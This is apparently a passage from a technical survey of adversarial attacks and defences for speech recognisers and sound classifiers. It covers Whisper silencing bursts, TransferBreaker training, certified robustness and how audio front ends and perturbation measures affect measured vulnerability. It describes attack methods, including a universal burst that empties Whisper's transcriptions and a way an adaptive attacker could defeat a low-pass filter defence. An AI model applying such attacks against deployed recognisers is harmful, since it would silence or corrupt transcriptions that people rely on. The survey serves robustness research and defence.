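| Prescott and colleagues | Base, LibriSpeech | L∞ of 0.005 | – | 76.78 |
| Liao and colleagues | Small, LibriSpeech | L∞ of 0.02 | 4.75 | 61.06 |
| Nafez and colleagues | Medium, Polish | SNR of 27 dB | 15.3 | 118.1 |
| Nafez and colleagues | Large V3 Turbo, Polish | SNR of 27 dB | 13.4 | 128.0 |

Every version of Whisper makes severe errors under at least one small perturbation. The attack with the loosest limit did the least damage, but this doesn't show that the small version is the most robust, because the attacks, languages and recordings also differ.

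Ordinary noise is much less harmful than adversarial perturbations. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper Medium on Polish speech, which lowered its error rate on clean audio to 9.6%. Background babble at an SNR of 15 dB raised the error rate to 12.9%. An adversarial perturbation at 27 dB, with about a sixteenth of the babble's energy, raised it to 86.7%, even though they had computed the perturbation on the original Whisper.

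The perturbation can still be audible. At 27 dB, the attacked speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, but only 3.0 on a measure of sound quality whose scale ends at about 4.5. Nafez and colleagues attribute the loss of quality mainly to a faint hiss in the pauses between words, where the limit on each sample is as high as during speech.

Wong and Shen tested a different kind of attack, which earlier researchers had designed to silence Whisper. Whisper writes its transcription piece by piece and stops when it produces an end marker. The attacker looks for one burst of sound that makes the end marker the most likely first output for many different recordings. For recordings x₁ to x_n and an added burst a, the attack maximises

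$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{end marker first}\mid a \text{ followed by } x_i), \qquad \|a\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The earlier work recommended ε = 0.02, but Wong and Shen found that about 0.005 was enough for the tiny and small English versions of Whisper. In a test on 250 recordings of talks, the burst produced empty transcriptions for 93.3% of recordings with the tiny version and 94.3% with the small one. The average word error rates were about 97%, which is close to the maximum for a silencing attack because an empty transcription scores exactly 100%.

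The burst worked only on the version it was made for. A burst computed on the small version silenced that version on 94.8% of recordings but never silenced the tiny version, and a burst computed on the tiny version also failed on the small one. Wong and Shen ran most experiments only once and on few recordings, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

They also report that filtering out frequencies above 6,500 to 7,000 Hz removed much of the attack's effect. However, they did not compute a new burst by passing gradients through the filter. An adaptive attacker could easily do this because filtering is a linear step with a simple backward rule.

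### TransferBreaker

Many organisations adapt a public speech recogniser to their own language and keep the result private. An attacker can compute a perturbation on the public model and use it against the private one. Nafez and colleagues measured how well this attack works on four public models: two versions of Whisper, plus Wav2Vec2 and MMS, which take the raw waveform. They adapted each to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic using Common Voice recordings.

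The attack raised the adapted models' average word error rate across all 12 combinations from 16.4% to 92.6%. Ordinary adversarial training, with perturbations computed on the model being trained, lowered the error rate under attack to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues' method, TransferBreaker, lowered it to 27.8%.

TransferBreaker computes half of its training perturbations on the public model. For the other half, it combines the gradients of the public model and the model being trained, moving gradually from the former to the latter. With f for the private model, h for its internal representation, h₀ for the public model's representation and d for the number of values in it, the training loss is

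$$L(f(x),y) + 4\,L(f(x+\delta),y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\|h(x+\delta)-h_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The last term keeps the representation of an attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one.

The protection depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The next table shows the published word error rates, averaged over Whisper Medium and Wav2Vec2, each in Polish and Portuguese. The surrogate is a model the attacker trains with the same defence on other recordings.

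| Training | Clean | Attack on public model | Attack on surrogate | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.5 | 91.6 | – | – |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 18.2 | 40.6 | – | 57.6 |
| Public-model perturbations only | 16.1 | 24.7 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| TransferBreaker | 17.0 | 25.9 | 44.6 | 57.8 |

TransferBreaker's advantage over ordinary adversarial training disappears when the attacker has the private model. Training only on the public model's perturbations gives slightly more protection against that one attack but much less against the others. The lower error rates in the second column therefore mostly reflect resistance to transfer, and the last column is a better measure of the model's own robustness.

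Nafez and colleagues' standard attack is PGD with momentum, run for 50 iterations, with the step size halved after ten iterations without progress. They compared it with other attacks at the same 27 dB budget, computing every attack on the public model. TransferBreaker's word error rate on clean audio, averaged over three models in Polish and Portuguese, is 15.8%.

| Attack | Word error rate (%) |
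|---|---|
| Standard attack, 50 iterations | 24.0 |
| PGD, 1,000 iterations | 24.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to speech | 23.2 |
| AutoAttack, two of its four parts | 22.4 |
| Standard attack with random changes to the sound | 26.0 |

The standard attack beat the reduced AutoAttack in all six cases, Carlini–Wagner in five and PGD with 1,000 iterations in four. On Portuguese speech with Whisper Medium, the longer PGD attack reached an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 21.7% for the standard attack. Changing the sound slightly at random in each iteration, for example by shifting it in time or filtering it, strengthened the attack in every case. Keeping the worst transcription of each recording across all the attacks would give a higher error rate than any in the table.

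In speech recognition, "AutoAttack" also differs from the version used on RobustBench. The DLR loss needs a ranking of class scores, and FAB needs a boundary between classes, but a transcription has neither. Nafez and colleagues kept only Square Attack and APGD with the transcription loss. They used Square Attack to change random squares of the spectrogram, then converted the result back to a waveform. This avoids the problem that a constant shift in the waveform barely changes the log-mel features.

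The comparison mainly measures which perturbations transfer from the public model to the private one. An attack that fits the public model more closely may work less well on the private one, so 1,000 iterations won't necessarily work better than 50. The white-box test used only the 50-iteration attack. Its error rates are lower bounds on the worst-case error, just as AutoAttack's robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

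### Adversarial training for environmental sounds

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues trained six image-style networks on four kinds of spectrogram from ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, making 48 combinations. They attacked each network before and after adversarial training with six methods, including DeepFool, a Carlini–Wagner attack and one black-box attack. They used FGSM, a single-step attack, for the adversarial training to save time.

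One study measured the success of attacks by an area under a curve, which it called the fooling rate. Before adversarial training, each attack was given enough iterations and a large enough perturbation to raise this rate above 90%. This required an L2 norm of at most 3. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a spectrogram of 1,568 × 768 values, changes each value by 0.0027. After adversarial training, the same limit gave fooling rates between 49% and 59%.

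Without the limit on perturbation size, the fooling rate rose above 90% again for every network. An unlimited attack should always succeed, because it can turn a dog bark into a siren, and a classifier that then labels the sound "siren" is right. Athalye and colleagues treat an unlimited attack that fails as a sign of gradient masking. Robustness training is meant to increase the perturbation that an attack needs, so this result alone doesn't mean the defence failed.

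By that measure, the training helped. The average perturbation needed to pass 90% grew by a factor of 1.37 to 2.89, with a mean of 2.0 over the 48 combinations. For example, if a network's answer changes at a distance of 0.05 before training and 0.10 after, an attack with a budget of 0.08 stops working, but one with a budget of 0.11 still succeeds.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 6.9% to 29.1%, apparently in percentage points. The stated training loss uses only attacked spectrograms, which may explain part of the drop. The attacks changed spectrograms rather than recordings, so the study doesn't show how much louder a perturbation in the actual sound would have to be.

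### Adversarial training for bird sounds

Heinrich and colleagues used adversarial training mainly to improve how well networks classify unfamiliar recordings. They trained the networks to identify bird species from recordings aimed at a single bird, then tested them on recordings from microphones left outdoors, which pick up wind, traffic and several species at once. Because a recording can have several correct labels, they report class mean average precision. This is the unweighted mean of each species' average precision, which is high when the network gives its highest scores for that species to the recordings that contain it.

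They trained two networks with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations of the log-mel values, again using a single-step attack. One version of the training perturbs the input to increase the classification loss, and the other to change the network's internal representation as much as possible. Both also penalise differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed inputs.

The table gives results for AudioProtoPNet, which classifies a sound by comparing it with learned examples. Clean precision is the average over seven test sets. The other columns give a robustness score under ten steps of PGD. A score near 1 means almost no loss of performance, and a score near 0 means a severe loss.

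| Training | Clean precision | Representation attack, ε = 0.01 | Representation attack, ε = 0.05 | Loss attack, ε = 0.01 | Loss attack, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Against representation attacks | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Against loss attacks | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The rise from 0.74 to 0.89, which Heinrich and colleagues highlight, applies only to attacks on the internal representation. Against attacks on the classification loss, which aim directly to cause wrong answers, even the best network scored 0.15 at a tenth of the attack budget used in training and had almost no robustness at half that budget. Single-step training may be the cause, since a network can learn to resist a single step without resisting ten smaller ones.

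The gain in clean precision is more surprising, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy for images and did so in the 2020 study of environmental sounds. The difference between training and test recordings probably contributed to the gain. Precision rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on the noisy test set where the network improved most, but stayed at 0.68 on the easiest set.

Heinrich and colleagues estimated how far each test set differs from its training data and compared that difference with the gain from adversarial training. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for training against representation attacks but only 0.43 for training against loss attacks. Seven test sets are too few to establish either relationship firmly.

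### Attacks that act like a microphone

Dettmer and colleagues limit the attacker to changes that resemble a different microphone or room, because a perturbation that changes every sample separately rarely occurs by accident. Their filter h multiplies each mel band by one factor, which stays the same for the whole recording. PGD searches for the factors within 1 ± ε that raise the loss most. At ε = 0.5, a band's value can fall or rise by up to half.

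One study tested attacks on two pretrained networks, a transformer with 128 mel bands and a convolutional network with 64, using Speech Commands, ESC-50 and a collection of musical notes. For each dataset, five copies of each network were trained from different random starts. Accuracy fell substantially even at small ε. PGD found significantly more damaging filters than random search in five of the six combinations of network and dataset.

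The attack may be weaker than it could be. If x is the spectrogram and x′ the filtered version, with entries for band i and frame j, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{ij}}.$$

The update formula printed in the paper adds up the gradients without multiplying each one by the corresponding value x. Suppose a band has values 10 and 0.1 in two frames, with gradients 0.5 and −1. The correct sum is 4.9, so the attack should make the band louder, but the unweighted sum is −0.5, which would make it quieter. If the code follows the printed formula, a corrected attack could lower accuracy further.

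The filter also represents a real microphone only if it acts before the logarithm, because after the logarithm a change in volume adds a constant to each band's value instead of multiplying it. The paper calls its input a mel spectrogram but doesn't specify whether the logarithm has been applied.

Adversarial training with these filters made the transformer more accurate under attack on all three datasets, but slightly reduced clean accuracy at higher training budgets. The benefit declined once the test budget exceeded the training budget. On the two larger datasets, training took up to ten times as long.

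### Proofs instead of attacks

Every result so far depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack might have shown the classifier to be less robust. A proof of robustness, like the certificates for images in the previous section, avoids this problem. As future work, Dettmer and colleagues propose formal verification of filter perturbations, in which a program called a verifier searches for such a proof.

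Bukhari, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025), in *Towards Verification-Aware Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, state such a property for a network N that classifies waveforms. With τ for the largest permitted change in any output score, the verifier has to prove that

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|N(x)-N(x_0)\|_\infty \le \tau.$$

This directly limits only the change in the scores. The predicted class also can't change if the top score leads by more than 2τ, because the top score can fall by at most τ and any other can rise by at most τ.

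When a network takes a log-mel spectrogram as input, a proof about the waveform must also cover the preprocessing. Verifiers for recurrent speech classifiers have done this by calculating bounds for each preprocessing step. The four-sample frame from the second section, (a, 0, −a, 0), shows why quiet sounds make this difficult. In this example, each sample can move by up to 0.01, and the constant c inside the logarithm is 10⁻⁶.

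| a | Possible power | Possible log power | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0324 to 0.0488 | −3.43 to −3.02 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.0020 | −13.8 to −6.2 | 7.6 |

The quiet frame gives the network a range almost 19 times as wide. Overlapping frames loosen the proof further if the verifier treats their ranges as independent, because it must then cover spectrograms that no recording could produce.

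Randomised smoothing avoids following ranges through the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If that class wins at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.9, R is 1.28σ. The share has to be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, which is slower than the original network because it needs many runs.

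For sound classifiers, measured robustness depends on where in the processing the noise is added. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, argue that a certificate is incomplete unless it specifies which representation it covers and how the preprocessing works. For example, if preprocessing multiplies the amplitude of a quiet recording by ten, a radius of 0.01 measured after that step corresponds to 0.001 in the original recording.

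*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* reports the same median radius, 0.007996, for its keyword and environmental sound datasets at σ = 0.0025. The radius formula gives this value when all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label and the probability of that label is estimated with 99.9% confidence. The matching medians may therefore reflect a limit set by the number of copies rather than equal robustness.

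That radius is also very small as a distance between waveforms. For speech with r = 0.1, sampled 16,000 times per second, it corresponds to an SNR of about 64 dB for a one-second recording and 71 dB for a five-second one. The 27 dB attacks on Whisper use perturbations about 70 times larger than the certified one-second limit, so a certificate of this size would not rule them out.

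## Does the choice of audio features change how vulnerable a classifier is?

Many of the speech and sound classifiers in the previous section take a log-mel spectrogram as input. A developer could instead use MFCCs, a plain spectrogram, the raw waveform or features that imitate human hearing more closely. A different front end could make attacks harder in two ways. It may remove directions that an attacker could have used, so that every successful perturbation has to be larger. Or it may leave those directions open and only make the gradient harder to follow, which is called gradient masking.

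A classifier with two inputs shows the difference. Suppose x₁ carries the sound that defines the class, and x₂ is a faint component that the classifier also relies on. The true class leads by m = x₁ + 3x₂, which is 0.8 at the input (0.5, 0.1). The table gives the L2 size of the perturbation that brings m to zero.

| Front end | Smallest perturbation | Found by a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
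| Removes x₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rounds x₂ in fine steps | about 0.25 | 0.80 |

Removing x₂ doubles the perturbation that an attacker needs. Rounding x₂ gives no real protection, but it makes the gradient for x₂ zero, so a gradient-based attack changes only x₁ and has to change it much more. The classifier that rounds x₂ therefore looks the most robust of the three.

A fair comparison of audio features requires an attack that propagates gradients back to the waveform, perturbations of comparable size, and a check for gradient masking. Each set of features also needs its own trained network, so differences in training can affect the result.

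### Raw waveform or log-mel spectrogram

Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, attacked five networks that sort recordings into 41 classes, such as telephones, cellos and tearing paper. Two of the networks use the DenseNet design, but one takes the raw waveform as input and the other takes a log-mel spectrogram. The researchers ran two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, on 246 recordings to find the smallest perturbation of each waveform that changed the network's classification. Both attacks succeeded on at least 98% of the recordings for every network.

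| Network | Input | Test accuracy (%) | DeepFool SNR (dB) | Carlini–Wagner SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Log-mel | 80.9 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| CRNN | Log-mel | 84.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| GCNN | Log-mel | 84.4 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| DenseNet | Log-mel | 89.9 | 55.4 | 55.7 |
| DenseNet | Raw | 86.1 | 41.8 | 45.6 |

Fooling the raw-waveform DenseNet took a perturbation 3.2 times as strong in amplitude with Carlini–Wagner and 4.8 times as strong with DeepFool. The logarithm's sensitivity to faint sounds may be part of the reason, since an attacker can add noise to near silence without lowering the SNR much. In one glockenspiel recording, the Carlini–Wagner attack added noise to the silence at the end, but DeepFool added little there.

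The size of the gap is uncertain. Subramanian and colleagues also ran targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks on 36 recordings of instruments, and the average SNR was between 93 and 109 dB for every pair of instruments. For a given recording, the smallest targeted perturbation can't be smaller than the smallest untargeted one, yet these targeted perturbations were at least 40 dB fainter than the untargeted average. The recordings differed, and the averages may cover only successful attacks, but the untargeted attacks may also have produced perturbations much larger than necessary. For the two DenseNets, the attacks used output probabilities instead of raw scores, which weakened the Carlini–Wagner attack on images.

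The evidence that the raw-audio network is harder to attack comes from a single pair of networks. The attack appears to have run end to end, and both perturbations are measured on the waveform, but nobody checked whether a stronger attack would eliminate the difference.

### Twelve deepfake detectors

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) made a larger comparison in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*. They tested six synthetic-speech detectors that take raw audio and six that take spectrograms, on five datasets. The table gives the average AUC for telling fake recordings from genuine ones. A successful attack can push the AUC below 0.5, the score for random guessing.

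| Attack | Raw-audio detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

PGD seems to do far more damage to the raw-audio detectors, while the other two iterative attacks do more damage to the spectrogram detectors. Neither difference is reliable, because the paper doesn't specify whether the gradient passed back through the spectrogram to the waveform, or what units the budget had for the spectrogram detectors. The budgets also varied by attack, from 0.001 to 0.2 for FGSM and from 0.003 to 0.06 for PGD.

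PGD was barely stronger than one-step FGSM on the spectrogram detectors, although it was much stronger on the raw-audio ones. Gradient masking or PGD's smaller maximum budget could explain this. Median filtering, which uses no gradient, lowered the spectrogram detectors' average to 0.44, not far above PGD's 0.35.

The published results for the spectrogram detectors also contain errors or unexplained coincidences:

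- One detector's AUC equals the average of the other five, after rounding, for every attack and dataset.
- On one dataset, each detector has exactly the same score under all four attacks.
- Some pairs of scores are mathematically impossible. Under FGSM, one detector has an AUC of 0.52 and an equal error rate of 0.24. At that error rate, it catches 76% of fakes while flagging 24% of genuine recordings, so its AUC must be at least 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58.

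Because of these problems, the spectrogram column can't be used to rank the two kinds of input by vulnerability. The raw-audio column still shows that PGD can defeat detectors that take the waveform directly.

### MFCCs, Fourier spectrograms and wavelets

In *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020), Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich trained the same image network design, ResNet-18, on MFCCs, short-time Fourier spectrograms and wavelet spectrograms. A wavelet transform compares the sound with short waves stretched to different lengths, which locates high frequencies more precisely in time. The 2022 version of the study, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, added mel spectrograms.

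The recordings came from ESC-50, its ten-class subset ESC-10, and UrbanSound8K. The researchers resized every spectrogram to 128 × 128 pixels and attacked them as images with six methods. They measured the fooling rate as an area under a curve and counted the gradients each attack computed per batch. The table gives both figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack, using the setting with the highest clean accuracy for each feature.

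| Features | ESC-10 | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 0.99 / 1,346 | 0.97 / 2,639 | 0.97 / 2,791 |
| Fourier | 0.99 / 2,008 | 0.99 / 2,353 | 0.97 / 3,342 |
| Mel | 0.98 / 1,893 | 0.97 / 2,675 | 0.93 / 3,521 |
| Wavelet | 0.95 / 4,205 | 0.92 / 4,575 | 0.93 / 4,684 |

Attacks on classifiers using wavelet features required up to three times as many gradients as attacks on those using MFCCs. Wavelet features also gave the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets. This goes against the study's broader claim that more accurate networks are easier to fool, though that claim fits better when comparing different settings of the same feature.

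A higher count means a slower attack, but not necessarily a larger perturbation. The study gives perturbation sizes for only one dog bark. Measured on the pictures rather than the recordings, the L2 norm the Carlini–Wagner attack needed was 1.47 for MFCCs, 1.73 for the Fourier spectrogram and 2.38 for wavelets.

The perturbation budgets had no fixed upper limit, and the results show possible signs of gradient masking. In 18 of the 27 settings for MFCC, Fourier and wavelet features, FGSM had a higher fooling rate than the longer of the two iterative attacks. The iterative attack may have got stuck, or FGSM may have used larger perturbations.

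When Esmaeilpour and colleagues drew the spectrograms using hue, saturation and brightness instead of their usual colours, the average fooling rates fell to between 0.61 and 0.88. Changing the colour scale hardly changes the information about the sound, yet it affected the fooling rate more than switching from MFCCs to wavelets did. An attack with no limit on its perturbation should succeed almost every time, so the lower rates probably reflect a weakness in the attacks.

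They also attacked networks trained on raw audio, and reduced their performance by only 30% on average. This small drop probably reflects a weak attack too, since Subramanian and colleagues fooled a raw-waveform network on at least 98% of recordings. The study shows that all four kinds of spectrogram are vulnerable to direct changes, but it can't rank them by the perturbation needed in the recording.

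### Features modelled on hearing

*Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Kavalerov, Zheng et al., 2021) adds a model of the brain's auditory cortex to a wake-word detector based on a design published by Amazon researchers. The model applies 48 filters to the log-mel spectrogram. Each filter responds to energy that varies at a particular rate over time and with a particular spacing across frequencies, as the energy in speech does. Steady noise should affect these features less.

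Kavalerov and colleagues looked for universal perturbations, single sounds that cause errors when added to many different recordings. They backpropagated gradients through the filters and the log-mel steps to the audio, and used the same L∞ budgets for both detectors. They trained three copies of each detector and attacked each copy four times with each of four methods. At the same level of distortion, the perturbations were always less effective against the cortical detector.

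The perturbations for that detector pulsed over time, while those for the ordinary one were steadier. The attack had therefore adapted to the new features, so at least some useful gradient reached the waveform. But Kavalerov and colleagues report no test for gradient masking, and accuracy fell more slowly under FGSM and PGD than under the other two methods. The result also applies only to universal perturbations. An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each recording has a much easier task and might remove the advantage.

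On clean audio, the cortical detector missed slightly more wake words than the ordinary detector (10% compared with 7%) when each was allowed one false alarm in ten hours. When each was allowed one false alarm per hour, both missed 5%. The first comparison is rough because the test sets were only three hours long.

The best evidence on hearing-based features comes from speech recognition. In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj (2024) trained a 13-million-parameter Conformer recogniser on each of nine kinds of features. Several use gammatone filters, which are shaped to imitate the inner ear's response. One sets to zero any frequency that a louder nearby frequency would make inaudible. Another, the difference of gammatones, subtracts a wide filter from a narrow one, so energy at neighbouring frequencies lowers the output.

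Shah and Raj ran untargeted PGD at the same SNR limits for each feature except two that performed poorly on clean speech. Word error rates rose least with the difference of gammatones and most with the log-mel spectrogram. Shah and Raj also ran a targeted attack that hides noise where human hearing is least likely to detect it. The last column below gives the word error rate between the output and the attacker's phrase, so 0 means the attack succeeded completely.

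| Features | Clean word error rate (%) | SNR under attack (dB) | Error against target phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 5.25 | 21.3 | 6.6 |
| Gammatone | 4.65 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Plain log spectrogram | 4.66 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| Power-normalised | 5.69 | 13.4 | 8.1 |
| Frequency masking | 5.71 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| Gammatone with masking | 5.02 | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

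The attack on difference-of-gammatones features used noise with about 4.3 times the amplitude of the noise used against log-mel features. A larger recogniser showed a similar gap, with SNRs of 13.6 dB for difference of gammatones and 25.1 dB for log-mel. However, the targeted test covered only ten recordings, and the attack was designed to make the noise hard to hear rather than as weak as possible.

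The attack on the plain log spectrogram needed about twice the amplitude of the attack on the log-mel spectrogram, although the plain version keeps about five times as many values. This counts against the idea that a front end protects a classifier by discarding detail. Mel filters may help an attacker, since they combine many high frequencies into a few bands. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) found that reversing the mel scale, to give finer detail at high frequencies, made adversarial speech easier to detect. That result is consistent with mel filters helping attackers but doesn't prove it.

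The gammatone features also replace the logarithm with a cube root, which is less sensitive to quiet sounds. When a frame becomes ten times quieter, the gradient of the logarithm grows tenfold, while that of the cube root grows 2.2-fold if the front end uses power or 4.6-fold if it uses magnitude. This difference can't explain all the results, because the plain spectrogram keeps the logarithm and still did better than log-mel.

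Some of the apparent robustness may come from gradient masking. Shah and Raj suspect this for frequency masking, because a frequency that the front end sets to zero passes back no gradient. The difference of gammatones could have a related problem. Its filter output can be close to zero even in loud speech, and the slope of a cube root grows without limit as its input approaches zero. At an output of 0.000001, a linear estimate from the gradient is that adding 0.001 will raise the cube root by 3.3, but the true increase is 0.09. An attack that follows such gradients may use much of its perturbation budget on the wrong parts of the signal.

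The targeted attack produced the exact target phrase on the difference-of-gammatones features, so their gradients were usable. These features had an advantage over log-mel under both attacks, with perturbations measured on the waveform. This is the strongest result here for changing the features, but it still needs a test with an attack adapted to the cube root, such as one that replaces it with a smoother function on the backward pass.

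### Do perturbations transfer between features?

Transfer attacks can get around gradient masking because they don't use the target classifier's gradients. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer between detectors with four kinds of input. Linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs) are like MFCCs but use evenly spaced filters. The attacks changed the waveform, with a reported SNR of 38 to 40 dB for every feature. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that fooled each detector.

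| Attack computed on | LFCC | MFCC | Spectrogram | Waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| MFCC | 100 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Spectrogram | 96 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| Waveform | 64 | 39 | 99 | 100 |

Perturbations transferred almost completely among the three spectral features. When Deng and colleagues changed settings such as the number of coefficients, at least 74% of the perturbations still worked. Switching between these features therefore gave little protection, and gradient masking can't have hidden the weakness.

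Deng and colleagues conclude from the zeros in the last column that raw-waveform detectors are a strong defence against attacks on the other features. But the waveform detector used RawNet, while the other three used ResNet. Perturbations computed on a RawNet detector that takes 64,600 samples also fooled a version that takes 48,000 only 1% of the time. Both versions use the raw waveform, so a difference in features can't explain that failure to transfer.

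Comparing the two DenseNets tested by Subramanian and colleagues better separates the effect of the features from that of the network. Perturbations made for the other networks fooled the raw version at most 0.2% of the time and the log-mel version at most 0.6%. These low rates are weak evidence of robustness, because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stop soon after crossing the decision boundary of the network they attack, and another network's boundary may be slightly further away.

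## When are an image perturbation and a sound perturbation the same size?

Shah and Raj could compare different kinds of audio features on one SNR scale because every attack changed a waveform. Images and recordings have no such common scale. A tester can apply the same L∞ budget to both, but the numbers represent brightness in an image and air pressure in a recording.

Audio researchers adopted the L∞ norm from image research. Carlini and Wagner based their distortion measure on the largest change to any sample because most work on images did the same. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, object that a limit borrowed from image research does not account for what people can hear.

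### Converting 8/255 into decibels

For a full-size perturbation, which changes every value by ε, the third section's conversion gives the SNR from the input's root-mean-square value r:

$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{r}{\epsilon}.$$

The table assumes r = 0.5 for a photograph and r = 0.05 for speech.

| ε | Image SNR (dB) | Speech SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 54 | 34 |
| 1/255 | 42 | 22 |
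| 0.01 | 34 | 14 |
| 8/255 | 24 | 4 |

At the usual image budget of 8/255, the perturbation has 0.4% of the image's energy but 39% of the speech's. The SNRs in the two columns differ by 20 dB at every budget because the image's root-mean-square value is ten times the speech's. For the speech to match the image's SNR of 24 dB, ε would have to be 0.0031, a tenth of the image budget. These are the lowest SNRs that each budget allows. If the attack changes only a quarter of the values, each by ε, the SNR is 6 dB higher.

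Pixels range from 0 to 1 and audio samples from −1 to 1, so 8/255 is 3.1% of the range for a pixel but 1.6% for a sample. Doubling the speech budget to match the 3.1% would lower the SNR to −2 dB, making the perturbation stronger than the speech.

The SNR also depends on where zero falls on the input's scale. A waveform swings around zero, but a pixel value of zero is black, so an image's root-mean-square value includes its average brightness. An image with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22 has r = 0.5. Subtracting the mean before computing the SNR lowers it from 24 dB to 17 dB. Conversely, storing the speech on a scale from 0 to 1, as (x + 1)/2, raises its SNR from 4 dB to 30 dB, because the perturbation halves and r rises to 0.5. The sound is the same in both cases. Subtracting the mean from both the image and the sound removes this dependence on the position of zero.

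Even then, a single SNR is an average over the whole input. If a spoken word fills half of a clip and the rest is silent, an average of 4 dB means that the SNR is 7 dB during the word and the silent half contains only noise. At 8/255, a dark photograph with r = 0.1 has an SNR of 10 dB, compared with 24 dB for the brighter one.

### A reversal of rank

Which of two classifiers looks weaker can depend on the measure of perturbation size. Suppose, for illustration, that an image classifier fails at a budget of 1/255 and a speech classifier fails at 0.001, with the same signal levels as before. The table is for a 224 × 224 colour image and one second of speech with a peak of 0.25. The peak ratio is Carlini and Wagner's measure.

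| Measure of the perturbation | Image classifier fails at | Speech classifier fails at | Weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm | 0.0039 | 0.0010 | Speech |
| L2 norm | 1.52 | 0.13 | Speech |
| SNR | 42 dB | 34 dB | Image |
| SNR, mean removed | 35 dB | 34 dB | Image, narrowly |
| Peak ratio | −48 dB | −48 dB | Neither |

The speech classifier is weaker by L∞ because it fails under a change about a quarter as large as the one the image classifier fails under. The image classifier is weaker by SNR, since it fails when the perturbation is 42 dB below the signal, while the speech classifier doesn't fail until the perturbation rises to 34 dB below the signal.

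At these signal levels, L∞ and SNR rank the two classifiers differently whenever the speech classifier's limit is between 0.1 and 1 times the image classifier's limit. Outside that range, both measures give the same ranking. For example, a speech classifier that failed at 0.0002 would be weaker than the image classifier by both measures, and one that withstood everything up to 0.005 would be stronger by both.

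The L∞ ranking can also change with the volume. Suppose the speech classifier ignores loudness and someone multiplies the recordings' amplitude by four. The perturbation needed to fool it also grows fourfold, from 0.001 to 0.004, so the SNR stays at 34 dB. But 0.004 is slightly more than 1/255, so the image classifier is now the weaker one by L∞, although neither classifier has changed.

### Does the number of values matter?

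Inputs also differ in their number of values, d. Consider a linear score whose weights are evenly spread and have a total length of 1, so that each weight is 1/√d or −1/√d. A signed step of size ε then changes the score by

$$\epsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \epsilon\sqrt d.$$

| Input | d | √d |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR image | 3,072 | 55 |
| One second of speech at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 126 |
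| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 388 |
| Ten seconds of speech at 16 kHz | 160,000 | 400 |

By this argument, the same L∞ budget moves the score for one second of speech 2.3 times as far as the score for a CIFAR image, but only a third as far as the score for a larger photograph. An L2 budget of ε moves the score by ε for any d. But if the tester holds the SNR fixed, the L2 budget has to grow with √d, so the change in score depends on dimension again.

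In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) extended this argument to neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed weights of a fixed size, so they predicted that an attack's effect would grow in proportion to d. But training usually starts with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The average size of each gradient entry then shrinks as 1/√d, and the effect of an L∞ attack grows as √d.

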